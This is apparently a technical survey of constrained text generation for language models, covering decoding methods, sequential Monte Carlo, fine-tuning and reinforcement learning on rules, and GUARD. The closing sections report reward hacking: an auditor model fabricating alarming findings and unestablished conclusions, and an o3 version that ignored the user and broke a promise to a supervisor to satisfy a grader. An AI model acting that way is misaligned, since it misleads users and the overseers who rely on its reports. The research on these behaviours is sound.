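The CommonGen results below all use GPT-2-large. They are satisfaction rates, not the more lenient coverage figures given for NeuroLogic and DECIDER.

| Method | Base model fine-tuned to use the keywords | Satisfaction rate (%) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Yes | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| A\*esque | Yes | 98.8 | 28.2 |
| Ctrl-G | Yes | 100 | 34.4 |
| GeLaTo | No | 100 | 29.0 |
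| Ctrl-G | No | 100 | 31.5 |

Ctrl-G beat A\*esque even when only A\*esque had a base model fine-tuned on the task. The base model in the last two rows had some fine-tuning on the same kind of text, but without keywords. NADO reached 88.8% on the development set with a fine-tuned base model. Ctrl-G also stayed at 100% when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of concepts to between six and nine.

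Zhang and colleagues' timings only partly support their description of Ctrl-G as much faster than A\*esque. Without keyword fine-tuning, A\*esque took 473 to 614 seconds per sentence and Ctrl-G took 4 to 22. With a fine-tuned base model, A\*esque took 9.6 seconds for four concepts and 11.4 for five, while Ctrl-G took 11.0 and 27.6. A smaller Markov model with 4,096 hidden states cut Ctrl-G's times to 2.3 and 5.7 seconds. Ctrl-G kept 128 drafts in its beam, compared with 20 for A\*esque, which may explain some of Ctrl-G's lead in quality.

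One test compared Ctrl-G, which uses look-ahead, with a fine-tuned version of GPT-2-small on filling gaps in short stories. The fine-tuned model had been trained on stories with about 15% of the text missing. Ctrl-G's BLEU-4 score was only 0.2 points higher with 13% of the text missing, but 3.4 points higher with 40% missing, so the fine-tuned model fell further behind as the task moved away from its training data.

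The largest test was a human study of text editing with 800 examples. The models had to continue a story or insert a passage into one. In some examples, the text had to include up to three given phrases, stay within a set word range, or both. Ctrl-G used TULU2-7B, a small open-weight model, with a Markov model of about 2 billion parameters. Three annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules. In the last column, a text counts only if it follows the rules and has an average rating above 3.

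| Task | Model | Quality | Satisfaction rate (%) | Valid and good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | TULU2, prompt only | 3.83 | 23 | 21 |
| Continuation | GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57 | 56 |
| Continuation | Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100 | 92 |
| Insertion | TULU2, prompt only | 2.71 | 12 | 6 |
| Insertion | GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36 | 24 |
| Insertion | Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100 | 79 |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often broke the rules. These results are from 2024, and current models follow instructions far better than GPT-4 did, so the gap is weak evidence about them. The comparison with TULU2 remains more informative, although Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned Ctrl-G's base model on 3,000 story continuations.

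The Ctrl-G paper did not measure how far Ctrl-G's outputs were from g. A Markov model is a much weaker model of language than the language model it imitates, and sampling more texts from Ctrl-G does not correct the Markov model's estimates. Ctrl-G also does not apply directly to qualities such as style, because no automaton defines them. *TRACE Back from the Future* uses a Markov model to estimate probabilities for those qualities, without a hard rule.

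### Correcting the proportions with weights

Rejection sampling gets the proportions exactly right but needs 1/Z drafts per accepted text. Importance sampling keeps all its drafts and corrects them with weights. It draws several drafts from a proposal q, such as local masking, and gives each one the weight

w(y) = a(y) b(y) / q(y).

It then picks one draft at random, with probability proportional to the draft's weight. A text that the proposal generates too often gets a low weight. For local masking, the weight of a valid text is the product of the feasible masses at its steps, which the decoder has already calculated.

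In the park example, assume again that only the proportions of the openings are wrong. Under local masking, a "Prices" sentence has a weight of 0.01 and a "Children" sentence 0.9. Ten drafts contain one "Children" sentence on average. If they contain exactly one, the decoder picks it with the ideal probability, 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.01), or 90.9%. But there is a 35% chance that all ten drafts open with "Prices", and then the decoder cannot pick a "Children" sentence, whatever the weights. The table shows how often the final choice opens with "Children", averaged over all possible sets of drafts.

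| Number of drafts | Local masking as proposal | Rough look-ahead (0.1 and 0.8) as proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 47.1% |
| 5 | 39.4% | 85.2% |
| 10 | 60.6% | 89.0% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| Ideal | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Both proposals approach the ideal share, but the rough look-ahead gets as close with ten drafts as local masking does with 50. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with KL(g‖q). That divergence is 1.80 nats for local masking here and 0.44 for the rough look-ahead, so local masking needs about four times as many drafts. The divergence can be much larger for long texts, and a proposal 20 nats from g would need roughly half a billion drafts.

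### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling finishes every draft before it compares them, including drafts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo compares them as they grow. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models at a cost similar to beam search. Researchers in this field call the drafts "particles". The method repeats three steps until every draft is complete:

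1. Propose: add one token to each unfinished draft, sampled from the proposal.
2. Reweight: multiply each draft's weight by the correction for that token. With local masking as the proposal, this is the feasible mass.
3. Resample: draw a new set of drafts from the current ones, in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal. Promising drafts may appear several times and poor ones may disappear.

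The second step can also include checks that are too slow to run on the whole vocabulary. Loula and colleagues, for example, run an unfinished program and set its weight to zero if it crashes. They resample only when the weights are very uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 1.2 for nine "Prices" drafts and one "Children" draft, so the ten drafts are equivalent to little more than one.

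Resampling helps only if the weights show a problem early. In the park example, local masking gives both openings the same weight until the model tries to end the sentence, so resampling doesn't help. A check during generation, or a look-ahead in the weights, can separate the openings sooner.

### Accuracy by number of drafts

Loula and colleagues measured accuracy on three of their four tasks: writing the goal of a planning problem in a formal language, analyzing data in Python, and writing SQL queries. The figures below are percentages for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The first column uses local masking, except for Python, where the model already wrote valid syntax and needed no mask. The other columns add the slower checks.

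| Task | Correction | One draft, uncorrected | 5 drafts | 10 drafts | 50 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | At the end | 8.6 | 21.6 | 25.7 | 39.3 |
| Planning goals | At each step | 8.6 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 61.1 |
| Python | At the end | 11.4 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 21.8 |
| Python | At each step | 11.4 | 22.4 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| SQL | At the end | 55.9 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| SQL | At each step | 55.9 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 62.2 |

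More drafts helped a lot with planning goals, somewhat with Python, and hardly at all with SQL. Loula and colleagues suggest that extra drafts help most where the slower checks are most informative.

Correcting the mask's proportions, without the slower checks, contributes more of the gain on some tasks than on others. On SQL with ten drafts and no checks, correction at the end raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.7%, well over half of the total gain. On planning goals without the checks, correction at the end made no significant difference, but correction at each step reached 40.1% with ten drafts and 59.5% with 50, close to the results with the checks. The checks therefore do not explain why extra drafts helped so much on planning. On Python there was no mask to correct, so the gain depended on the checks.

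The checks also used unusually good information. The planning check simulated the correct plan, and the Python check ran each program on the test case provided with the problem, though only to look for crashes.

The slower checks took up to about 31 milliseconds per token on average. That figure does not include the cost of generating several drafts.

### Better proposals from a Markov model

Dang and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their probabilistic proposal is a weighted geometric mean of the base model's probabilities and those of a Markov model under the rule, as in GeLaTo's version for fine-tuned models. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the proposal's errors. Unlike Ctrl-G, the method accepts nondeterministic automata, which can be far smaller than deterministic ones. The Markov model then counts a text once for every accepting path, which distorts the proposal, but the sequential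 Monte Carlo weights correct for this.

On 500 SQL questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B depended on the number of drafts as follows.

| Proposal | 1 draft | 4 drafts | 8 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget-aware masking | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| With Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one draft, there is nothing to resample, so the Markov model's errors stay in the output and it does worse than simple masking. With four drafts, it does better than the other methods. With eight, its advantage over budget-aware masking is too small to be meaningful on 500 questions. On function calls in JSON, the largest Markov model reached 69.2% accuracy with two drafts, compared with 68.2% for local masking, and 71.6% with 16 drafts, compared with 69.7%.

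The Markov model also makes each token more expensive. Dang and colleagues measured these times for function calls on one H100 graphics processor.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Local masking | 1.83 | 1.08 |
| Budget-aware masking | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Markov model, 1,024 hidden states | 5.26 | 3.11 |
| Markov model, 4,096 hidden states | 8.23 | 4.87 |
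| Markov model, 16,384 hidden states | 17.30 | 10.2 |

Needing fewer drafts therefore doesn't always reduce the total computing time. The SQL test used the smallest Markov model. If the slowdowns in that test were similar, four drafts with this model would take about 12 times as much computing time as one unconstrained draft and reach 67.9%. Eight drafts with budget-aware masking would take about nine times as much and reach 69.0%. Masking suits syntax rules because a capable model mostly follows them anyway. A Markov model should be more useful when the rule requires planning, and Dang and colleagues found a substantial advantage on CommonGen, where they also included the Markov model's look-ahead in the weights.

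Sampling 2 million texts for distillation took about two GPU hours, and fitting the Markov model took another 0.2 to 3 GPU hours, depending on its size. Distillation does not have to be repeated for a new rule, but it does for a new base model and may for a very different kind of text.

### Which guarantees are exact

Whether every output is valid and whether valid texts appear in the right proportions are separate questions, and the methods differ on both.

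| Method | Is every returned text valid? | Are the proportions those of g? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Yes | Exactly |
| FUDGE or NADO | No | Only with perfect predictions |
| Ctrl-G | Yes, within the token limit | Only with a perfect Markov model |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with local masking | Only if a draft finishes in time | In the limit of many drafts |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with budget-aware masking or a Markov model | Yes, within the token limit | In the limit of many drafts |

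The guarantees for Ctrl-G and budget-aware masking hold only if at least one valid text fits within the limit. Rejection sampling may take impractically long to return anything, though a trained model can give it better drafts to filter.

Sequential Monte Carlo's guarantee applies only as the number of drafts grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues object to the method partly because it does not guarantee how fast the proportions converge. With few drafts, a good opening may never appear. Resampling can also fill the set with copies of one early draft, which eliminates any continuation that only a discarded draft could have reached.

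The effective sample size does not reliably reveal these failures. If all ten drafts in the park example open with "Prices", their weights are equal, so the effective sample size is ten, the maximum. Yet the opening that should appear 91% of the time is missing.

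## Training the model to follow the rule

A decoder that estimates the chance of meeting the rule must repeat the estimate for every token of every output. Training does comparable work once and stores the result in the model's weights. A perfectly trained model would start ten of every eleven sentences with "Children", end them all in the park, and write at its usual speed, though real training only partly achieves this.

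### Fine-tuning on outputs that pass

The simplest procedure needs only the base model and a checker. A developer samples many texts, deletes those that fail the check and fine-tunes the model on the rest. For the park rule, about 990 of 10,000 samples pass, and about 900 of those begin with "Children".

Fine-tuning lowers a loss, here the average of −log p(y) over the examples, where p is the model being trained. Kim and colleagues show that this loss equals KL(g‖p) plus a constant. With unlimited examples and a network flexible enough to fit them, fine-tuning would therefore produce g itself.

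The loss can fall a long way before the model obeys the rule. In the park example, KL(g‖p) is 2.31 nats before training. A model that learns the right proportions of openings but nothing about endings lowers it to 0.51, 78% of the possible improvement, but still breaks the rule in 18% of its sentences.

Rules that the base model's texts rarely satisfy also leave few examples for training. Only one in 435 Gemma-2B texts contained "amazing", so 800,000 samples provide about 1,840 examples. In this test, fine-tuning improved the model at first and then stopped helping. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of examples and the growing gap between the model in training and the base model that wrote the examples.

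They had more success with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which keeps drawing new texts from the model as it trains. It weights each passing text by g(y)/p(y). If training has made "Children" sentences more common than they are under g, their weight drops below 1 and they have less influence on the next update. The model also produces more passing texts as it improves. To avoid a slow start, Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on passing texts that it wrote when a prompt asked for the word.

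After this training, 41.6% of the model's texts contained "amazing", up from 0.23%. In a second test, GPT-2 had to continue a story with an unhappy opening and give it a happy ending, defined as a score above 0.98 from a sentiment classifier. The share of stories that did this rose from 0.5% to 30.6%. In both tests, most outputs still broke the rule after training.

A ban on a word is harder to teach from examples than a requirement to use one. If the base model uses a forbidden word in one text in a hundred, filtering removes that text, and the other 99 look like ordinary output, with nothing to show that the word is banned. Kim and colleagues expect that fine-tuning would need a huge dataset to make such a word much rarer. The ideal distribution also makes text that tends to lead up to the word less likely. Under a ban on "malaria", for example, a text that begins by warning about mosquitoes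 becomes less likely from its first words.

### Reinforcement learning with the checker as reward

Reinforcement learning also uses the outputs that fail, so it can push a forbidden word down directly once the model has written it. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a set of university lecture notes, outlines a common version named GRPO:

1. The model writes 16 to 64 answers to the same prompt.
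2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive result more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose two of 16 sentences end in the park. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each passing sentence gets 2.65 and each failing one gets −0.38.

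Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write r(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The goal is then to find the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖a).

The first term is the average reward. The best distribution has an exact formula:

p\*(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / C, where C = Σ a(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The proof rewrites the objective as β log C − β KL(p‖p\*). Only the second term depends on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p equals p\*.

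If valid texts get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, p\* multiplies the probability of each valid text by exp(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At β = 0.25, the factor is 54.6, so the satisfaction rate in the park example is 0.099 × 54.6 / (0.099 × 54.6 + 0.901), or 85.7%. The table shows how this rate changes with β.

| β | Satisfaction rate | Violations per million | "Prices" openings, all outputs | "Prices" openings, valid outputs |
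|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 901,000 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 23.0% | 770,000 | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 44.8% | 552,000 | 58.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.25 | 85.7% | 143,000 | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 413 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The last column never changes because every valid text gets the same factor, so the valid texts keep their ideal proportions at any β. With local masking, every finished text follows the rule, but 90% of the valid sentences open with "Prices".

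The same β produces different satisfaction rates for different rules. The base model uses the word "amazing" much less often than it ends a sentence in the park, so β = 0.1 would leave about 19,300 violations per million for the "amazing" rule, compared with 413 for the park rule. In a model that serves many users, the base model's compliance rate differs for every prompt, so violations would concentrate on the prompts where it was least likely to comply.

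### Why real training falls short of the optimum

The formula for p\* assumes that training can set the probability of each text separately and exactly. In practice, the program estimates each update from a few samples. If all 16 answers in a group fail, step 3 gives each of them zero, so the group provides no information about how to pass. This happens to 19% of groups in the park example and would happen to 96% of groups for "amazing". With 64 answers per group, it would still happen to 86% of groups for "amazing".

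The same problem returns once the model has nearly learned the rule. At a satisfaction rate of 99.96%, more than 99% of groups of 16 contain no violation, and in those groups the reward provides no information about how to remove the remaining violations.

Small samples also affect the proportions. A draft that opens with "Prices" and ends in the park has a probability of 0.009 under the base model, so only 13.5% of groups contain one. Most early updates therefore reinforce only sentences about children. The penalty should eventually restore the balance, but if it is weak or training is short, drafts that open with "Prices" may almost disappear before that happens. Without a penalty, a model that always writes the same valid sentence gets as much reward as g, which is one way training can reduce variety.

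The network uses the same weights for all texts, so an update that makes one text more likely also changes the probabilities of others, which introduces further errors. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the effective size of the reward as the satisfaction rate changes, so the formula with a fixed β only roughly describes a GRPO run.

### Can a trained model ever reach zero violations?

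Fine-tuning cannot make a text impossible if the base model could write it, because a language model computes each token's probability from the exponential of a score, and an exponential is never zero. Kim and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to reinforcement learning and to training on preferences.

How much that matters depends on how small the remaining probability is. At β = 0.05, the optimum for the park rule has one violation in 53 million outputs, which is probably less often than a typical checker makes a mistake. But that rate is for one prompt, and a user who tries many may find one that makes a violation much more likely. The models that Kim and colleagues trained had violation rates of 58.4% and 69.4%, so the impossibility of reaching zero was not the practical problem for them.

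Many services use truncated sampling, which sets the probabilities of less likely tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. A service may therefore be unable to produce some texts that have positive probability under its trained model.

If each sentence at the park optimum with β = 0.1 passes or fails on a single token near the end, the wrong token has a probability of 0.45% after "Prices" and 0.0005% after "Children". Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 removes the wrong token in both cases, so every sentence passes. A threshold of 0.9 also removes "Prices" as an opening, because "Children" alone has a probability of 90.9%.

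On the untrained base model, the same threshold of 0.9 lowers the satisfaction rate from 9.9% to zero, because it keeps only "Prices" as the opening and then only the wrong token, which has a probability of 99% after "Prices". Truncation removes low-probability tokens whether or not they break the rule. It can remove remaining violations after successful training, but it guarantees compliance only if the wrong tokens fall below the cutoff in every text the model could write, and no one can test them all. Kim and colleagues avoided top-k and nucleus sampling because both distort the model's distribution.

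### Rules that no efficient model can match

The impossibility theorem mentioned earlier concerns computing time. Kim and colleagues call a model efficient if the time it needs to predict the next token grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, which is true of all standard language models. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. It shows that for some efficient base model and some efficient checker, no efficient next-token model matches g.

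The proof uses texts that state a logic puzzle and then propose a solution, such as

x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3 ; ¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 # 1 1 0

The part before # contains two conditions, and the digits make x1 and x2 true and x3 false. Both conditions hold, so the text passes. With the digits 0 1 0, the first condition fails. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The base model can write any puzzle followed by any proposed solution, and the checker quickly tests whether the solution works.
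2. Under g, a puzzle has a positive probability only if it has a solution.
3. If an efficient model matched g, anyone could find out whether a puzzle has a solution by running the model on it and seeing whether its probability is above zero.
4. This would be a quick test for a problem that has no quick test if P ≠ NP. The model therefore cannot exist.

An ordinary trained model can never match g exactly, because g gives invalid texts a probability of zero. The theorem adds that blocking tokens cannot solve the problem in general, because the same argument applies to models that give some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

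For most rules that developers train on, the theorem matters little in practice. It shows that some hard cases exist, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is one of them or limit how close an approximation can get. Some rules are easy to match exactly. For example, if a text must begin with certain words, a developer can supply those words and let the base model continue. Kim and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that even rules as simple as requiring or forbidding a word have no exact solution for neural networks.

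The difficulty in the proof also comes from writing the puzzle before the solution. A program that chose the solution first and then wrote conditions to fit it would never produce an unsolvable puzzle. A model that reasons before it answers could also choose the solution first. This approach doesn't help if the user supplies the puzzle, as in a hard scheduling problem, where a solver is a better choice than more training.

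The results for "amazing" suggest that ordinary learning problems matter more than either limit. Including one word in a 30-token text doesn't require solving a hard problem, yet the trained model failed to do it more than half the time.

### Reinforcement learning on JSON schemas

In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama models to write JSON that fits a given schema. They collected about 40,700 real schemas, with an average nesting depth of 16.7, and set aside 3,746 of them for testing.

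Fine-tuning was difficult because neither automatic generators nor prompted models could produce enough good examples of valid JSON for the complex schemas. Reinforcement learning doesn't require such examples, only a way to score the model's own attempts. The reward combined a schema checker with a learned reward model. The checker gave partial credit for the share of tokens that were correct, and if the JSON did not parse, it split the text at the error and scored the pieces. The model also learned to write short comments about the structure as it generated the JSON, and the final check ignored these comments.

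The table shows the percentage of outputs that passed every check. The custom formats are instructions in ordinary language inside the schema, such as a rule for strong passwords. The special characters need escaping with backslashes so that the JSON remains readable.

| Model | Complex schemas | Custom formats | Special characters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.3 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 36.5 |
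| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 46.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 78.7 | 69.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3B | 49.8 | 27.3 | 8.4 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 71.7 | 45.5 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3B, reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 72.5 |

Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning in every column, but the larger model still failed one time in five. A mask would prevent most failures on complex schemas, at least when the output finishes within the token limit. Training has a clearer advantage on the custom formats, because a decoder cannot enforce an instruction written only in ordinary language until someone turns it into a pattern.

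A shorter experiment on the 3B model, with 10,000 samples, tested the parts of the method separately. A plain pass-or-fail reward raised the overall rate from 28.5% to 31.2%. Adding partial credit brought it to 35.6%, while adding the comments brought it to 44.9%. The comments helped more, but they make every output longer, so they also require more compute at generation time.

### Rules outside the training data

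The test schemas were new to the models, but they came from the same sources as the training schemas and posed the same three kinds of task. Lu and colleagues also tried a different task, calling software tools through JSON. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, all tests | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| 8B, simple calls | 72.1 | 72.1 |
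| 8B, making no call when no tool fits | 25.5 | 65.7 |
| 3B, all tests | 64.1 | 57.0 |
| 3B, simple calls | 74.0 | 65.5 |
| 3B, making no call when no tool fits | 47.2 | 45.0 |

The paper presents both reinforcement-learning results as successes, but fine-tuning did better on the 3B model. The 8B model's lead came largely from avoiding unnecessary calls, not from writing simple calls more accurately. The comparison also favours fine-tuning in one respect, because the fine-tuning data included tool calls in JSON. These results don't show that either method transfers better.

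Training on a wider range of checkable instructions has been less successful. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues described earlier, training with checkers as the reward raised average rule satisfaction to only 44.9%.

Current models follow simple instructions well but have trouble when rules apply to parts of an answer. Mao and Chen (2026) note in *IFHierBench* that leading models, including some with fewer than 10 billion parameters, score above 80% on IFEval, a common test whose rules each apply to the whole answer. Their test has 600 prompts with rules up to three levels deep. In one prompt, the model must write a news brief as a JSON object with a headline and three bullet points. The headline must contain "report" and "policy" in at most 60 characters, and each bullet point can have at most 15 words. The best of seven leading models satisfied all the rules in only slightly more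 than half of the prompts, and accuracy fell sharply as the rules went deeper.

Many of the individual rules come from IFEval, so the models were probably familiar with them. The drop therefore suggests that the ability to follow a rule alone does not fully carry over to following it inside a larger structure. But part of the drop may come from the number of rules. If a model follows each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, it follows six of them together only 53% of the time. A proper test of transfer would train a model on some kinds of rule and measure it on others, and scores from finished commercial models cannot substitute for that test.

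Nested rules are common. Among 606 prompts from real applications that specified a format, Mao and Chen found that 67.8% had at least one rule nested inside another structure.

A better prompt may be enough, so it is worth testing one before training a model. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the required JSON format. Without a prompt that described the format, no answer counted, although 77% to 85% were mathematically correct. With a short handwritten prompt, 44% of Llama's answers counted, as did 74% of Qwen's. None of Gemma's did, because it put its JSON inside a formatted code block that the test could not read.

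Galeone and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 examine the model's mistakes and rewrite the prompt several times. This raised the three models' scores to between 84% and 87% without changing their weights. A model may therefore fail at first because it lacks information about the format, and comparing a trained model with a poorly prompted one can exaggerate the effect of training.

### Reward models in place of a checker

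When a rule has no exact checker, as with "be polite", reinforcement learning can use a reward model's scores as r(y). Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model.

A reward model makes mistakes, and a lower β magnifies them because the formula for p\* puts the model's score in an exponent. Suppose a reward model for the park rule gives 1 to valid sentences and 0 to most invalid ones, but 1.5 to those that praise the park at length and then end with other words. These make up one in a thousand of the base model's sentences. The table shows the optimum under this reward.

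| β | Average score | Outputs that exploit the mistake | Satisfaction rate | Satisfaction rate with an exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.2% | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 6.0% | 80.6% | 85.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 10.4% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 99.96% |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 99.6% | 0.4% | More than 99.99% |

The satisfaction rate rises at first and then collapses, even though the average score keeps improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Because the score alone doesn't show the collapse, a developer has to test samples another way, for example with human reviewers, and stop training when the two measures begin to diverge. A stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation but also keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, which includes breaking the rule.

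Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to produce alarming findings artificially. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward on models with a known hidden behaviour, and the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established.

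They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. To keep false alarms low, they also had to include models with nothing to find. When such models made up half of the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. For a reward model that represents a rule, the equivalent would be to include cases where the tempting answer is wrong, such as long, pleasant sentences about the park that end with other words.

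### Learning to please the grader

Training can also spread traits that the reward does not test. The park checker examines only the ending, but outputs that open with "Children" pass more often, so that opening becomes more common too. The Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this effect. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. For the "Children" opening, the covariance is 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.099 = 0.0801. Dividing by 0.099 gives 0.809, which takes the opening from 10% to 90.9%, the same share as after filtering.

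*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea inside a model. The experiment rewarded correct answers to school math problems and tracked features of the model's activity over 20 training steps. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether the feature would strengthen or weaken, although the size of the change varied.

One habit that could spread this way is working out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that does this passes the checker during training, as does one that follows the developer's intention, so the satisfaction rate cannot distinguish them. They may behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent.

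In one example the researchers picked out, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user and aimed to satisfy the grader. The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

Højmark and colleagues measured this tendency by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about what its grader rewards, then comparing their behaviour. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the rates were 40% and 24%.

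A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests in which the grader preferred one programming style and the users or developers preferred another, although its strength varied. Sensitivity to the preferences of other groups changed little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average gap between the two copies from 33 to 86 percentage points.

More training examples may not solve the problem. Developers could add cases where the grader's known habits conflict with the rule and correct the scores in those cases. But a model that predicts the corrected scores will again earn full reward, so training will not penalise it.

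Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In a course project, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Results may differ between models because some had more varied training. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Anticipating the grader can help on every task, unlike a habit that helps only with park sentences. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such explanations on real training runs.

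## Combining training with enforcement at generation time

Enforcing a rule during generation guarantees valid text, which training alone does not, but it can be slow or distort the output. Training the model on the rule first reduces both problems, because when the model already follows the rule most of the time, the decoder rarely has to discard a draft or block a token.

### Redrawing from a trained proposal

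Kim and colleagues combine the two in a method called GUARD, which has two stages:

1. Train a proposal, an ordinary language model that approximates the ideal distribution g.
2. To produce a text, draw drafts from the proposal until one passes the checker, and return that draft.

The second stage is rejection sampling from the trained model instead of the base model. Every text it returns is valid, even if the training went badly, because the checker has accepted it. The trained model only needs some chance of writing a valid text. The rule can be anything a program can check, including rules that no automaton can express. Kim and colleagues argue that a method needs some step of this kind to guarantee valid text while staying close to g, since their impossibility theorem rules out an efficient next-token model that matches g in every case.

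In the park example, the base model needs about 10.1 drafts per accepted sentence. The reinforcement-learning optimum with β = 0.25 produces a valid sentence 85.7% of the time, so it needs only about 1.17. Three drafts in a row fail 73% of the time with the base model and 0.3% of the time with the trained one. The trained model also produces valid sentences in their ideal proportions, so in this case GUARD produces exactly g.

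### One target for speed and fidelity

Write p for the proposal, A for its acceptance rate (the share of its drafts that pass) and p′ for the distribution of the accepted texts. Kim and colleagues prove that

KL(g‖p) = KL(g‖p′) − log A.

Redrawing divides the probability of every valid text by A, so p(y) = A · p′(y). The proof substitutes this into the formula for KL(g‖p), which separates out the term −log A.

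The first term on the right measures how far the final output is from the ideal. The second is zero if every draft passes and grows by 0.69 each time the average number of drafts doubles. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed KL(g‖p). If training reduces KL(g‖p) to 0.15 nats, at least 86% of drafts will pass and the final output will be within 0.15 nats of g.

The table applies the identity to four proposals for the park rule. The third proposal has learned how often each opening should occur, but it has learned nothing about endings.

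| Proposal | Drafts that pass | Drafts per text | −log A | KL(g‖p′) | KL(g‖p) | Outputs that open with "Prices" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 10.1 | 2.31 | 0 | 2.31 | 9.1% |
| Local masking, if every text finishes | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 90% |
| Right openings, old endings | 81.9% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement-learning optimum, β = 0.25 | 85.7% | 1.17 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 9.1% |

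The total can fall even if one of its terms doesn't. Redrawing from the base model is slow but already gives exactly g, so training can't improve its fidelity. The third proposal is much faster, but it makes "Prices" far too rare, because it has already cut that opening to its ideal share before the checker rejects 99% of the drafts that use it.

The identity shows why KL(g‖p) is a better target than the acceptance rate alone. A proposal that produces only valid sentences about children has a perfect acceptance rate, but its KL(g‖p) is infinite because it never produces valid sentences about prices. Training on KL(g‖p) penalises both slow and distorted proposals, in the same units.

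### GUARD's two experiments

Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on the two rules from the previous section, which require a text to include the word "amazing" and a story with a sad opening to end happily. They used five story openings, including one about an uncle who falls ill and can't afford health care.

| Rule | Acceptance rate, base model | Acceptance rate, trained proposal | Drafts per text, before and after |
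|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 → 2.4 |
| Happy ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 → 3.3 |

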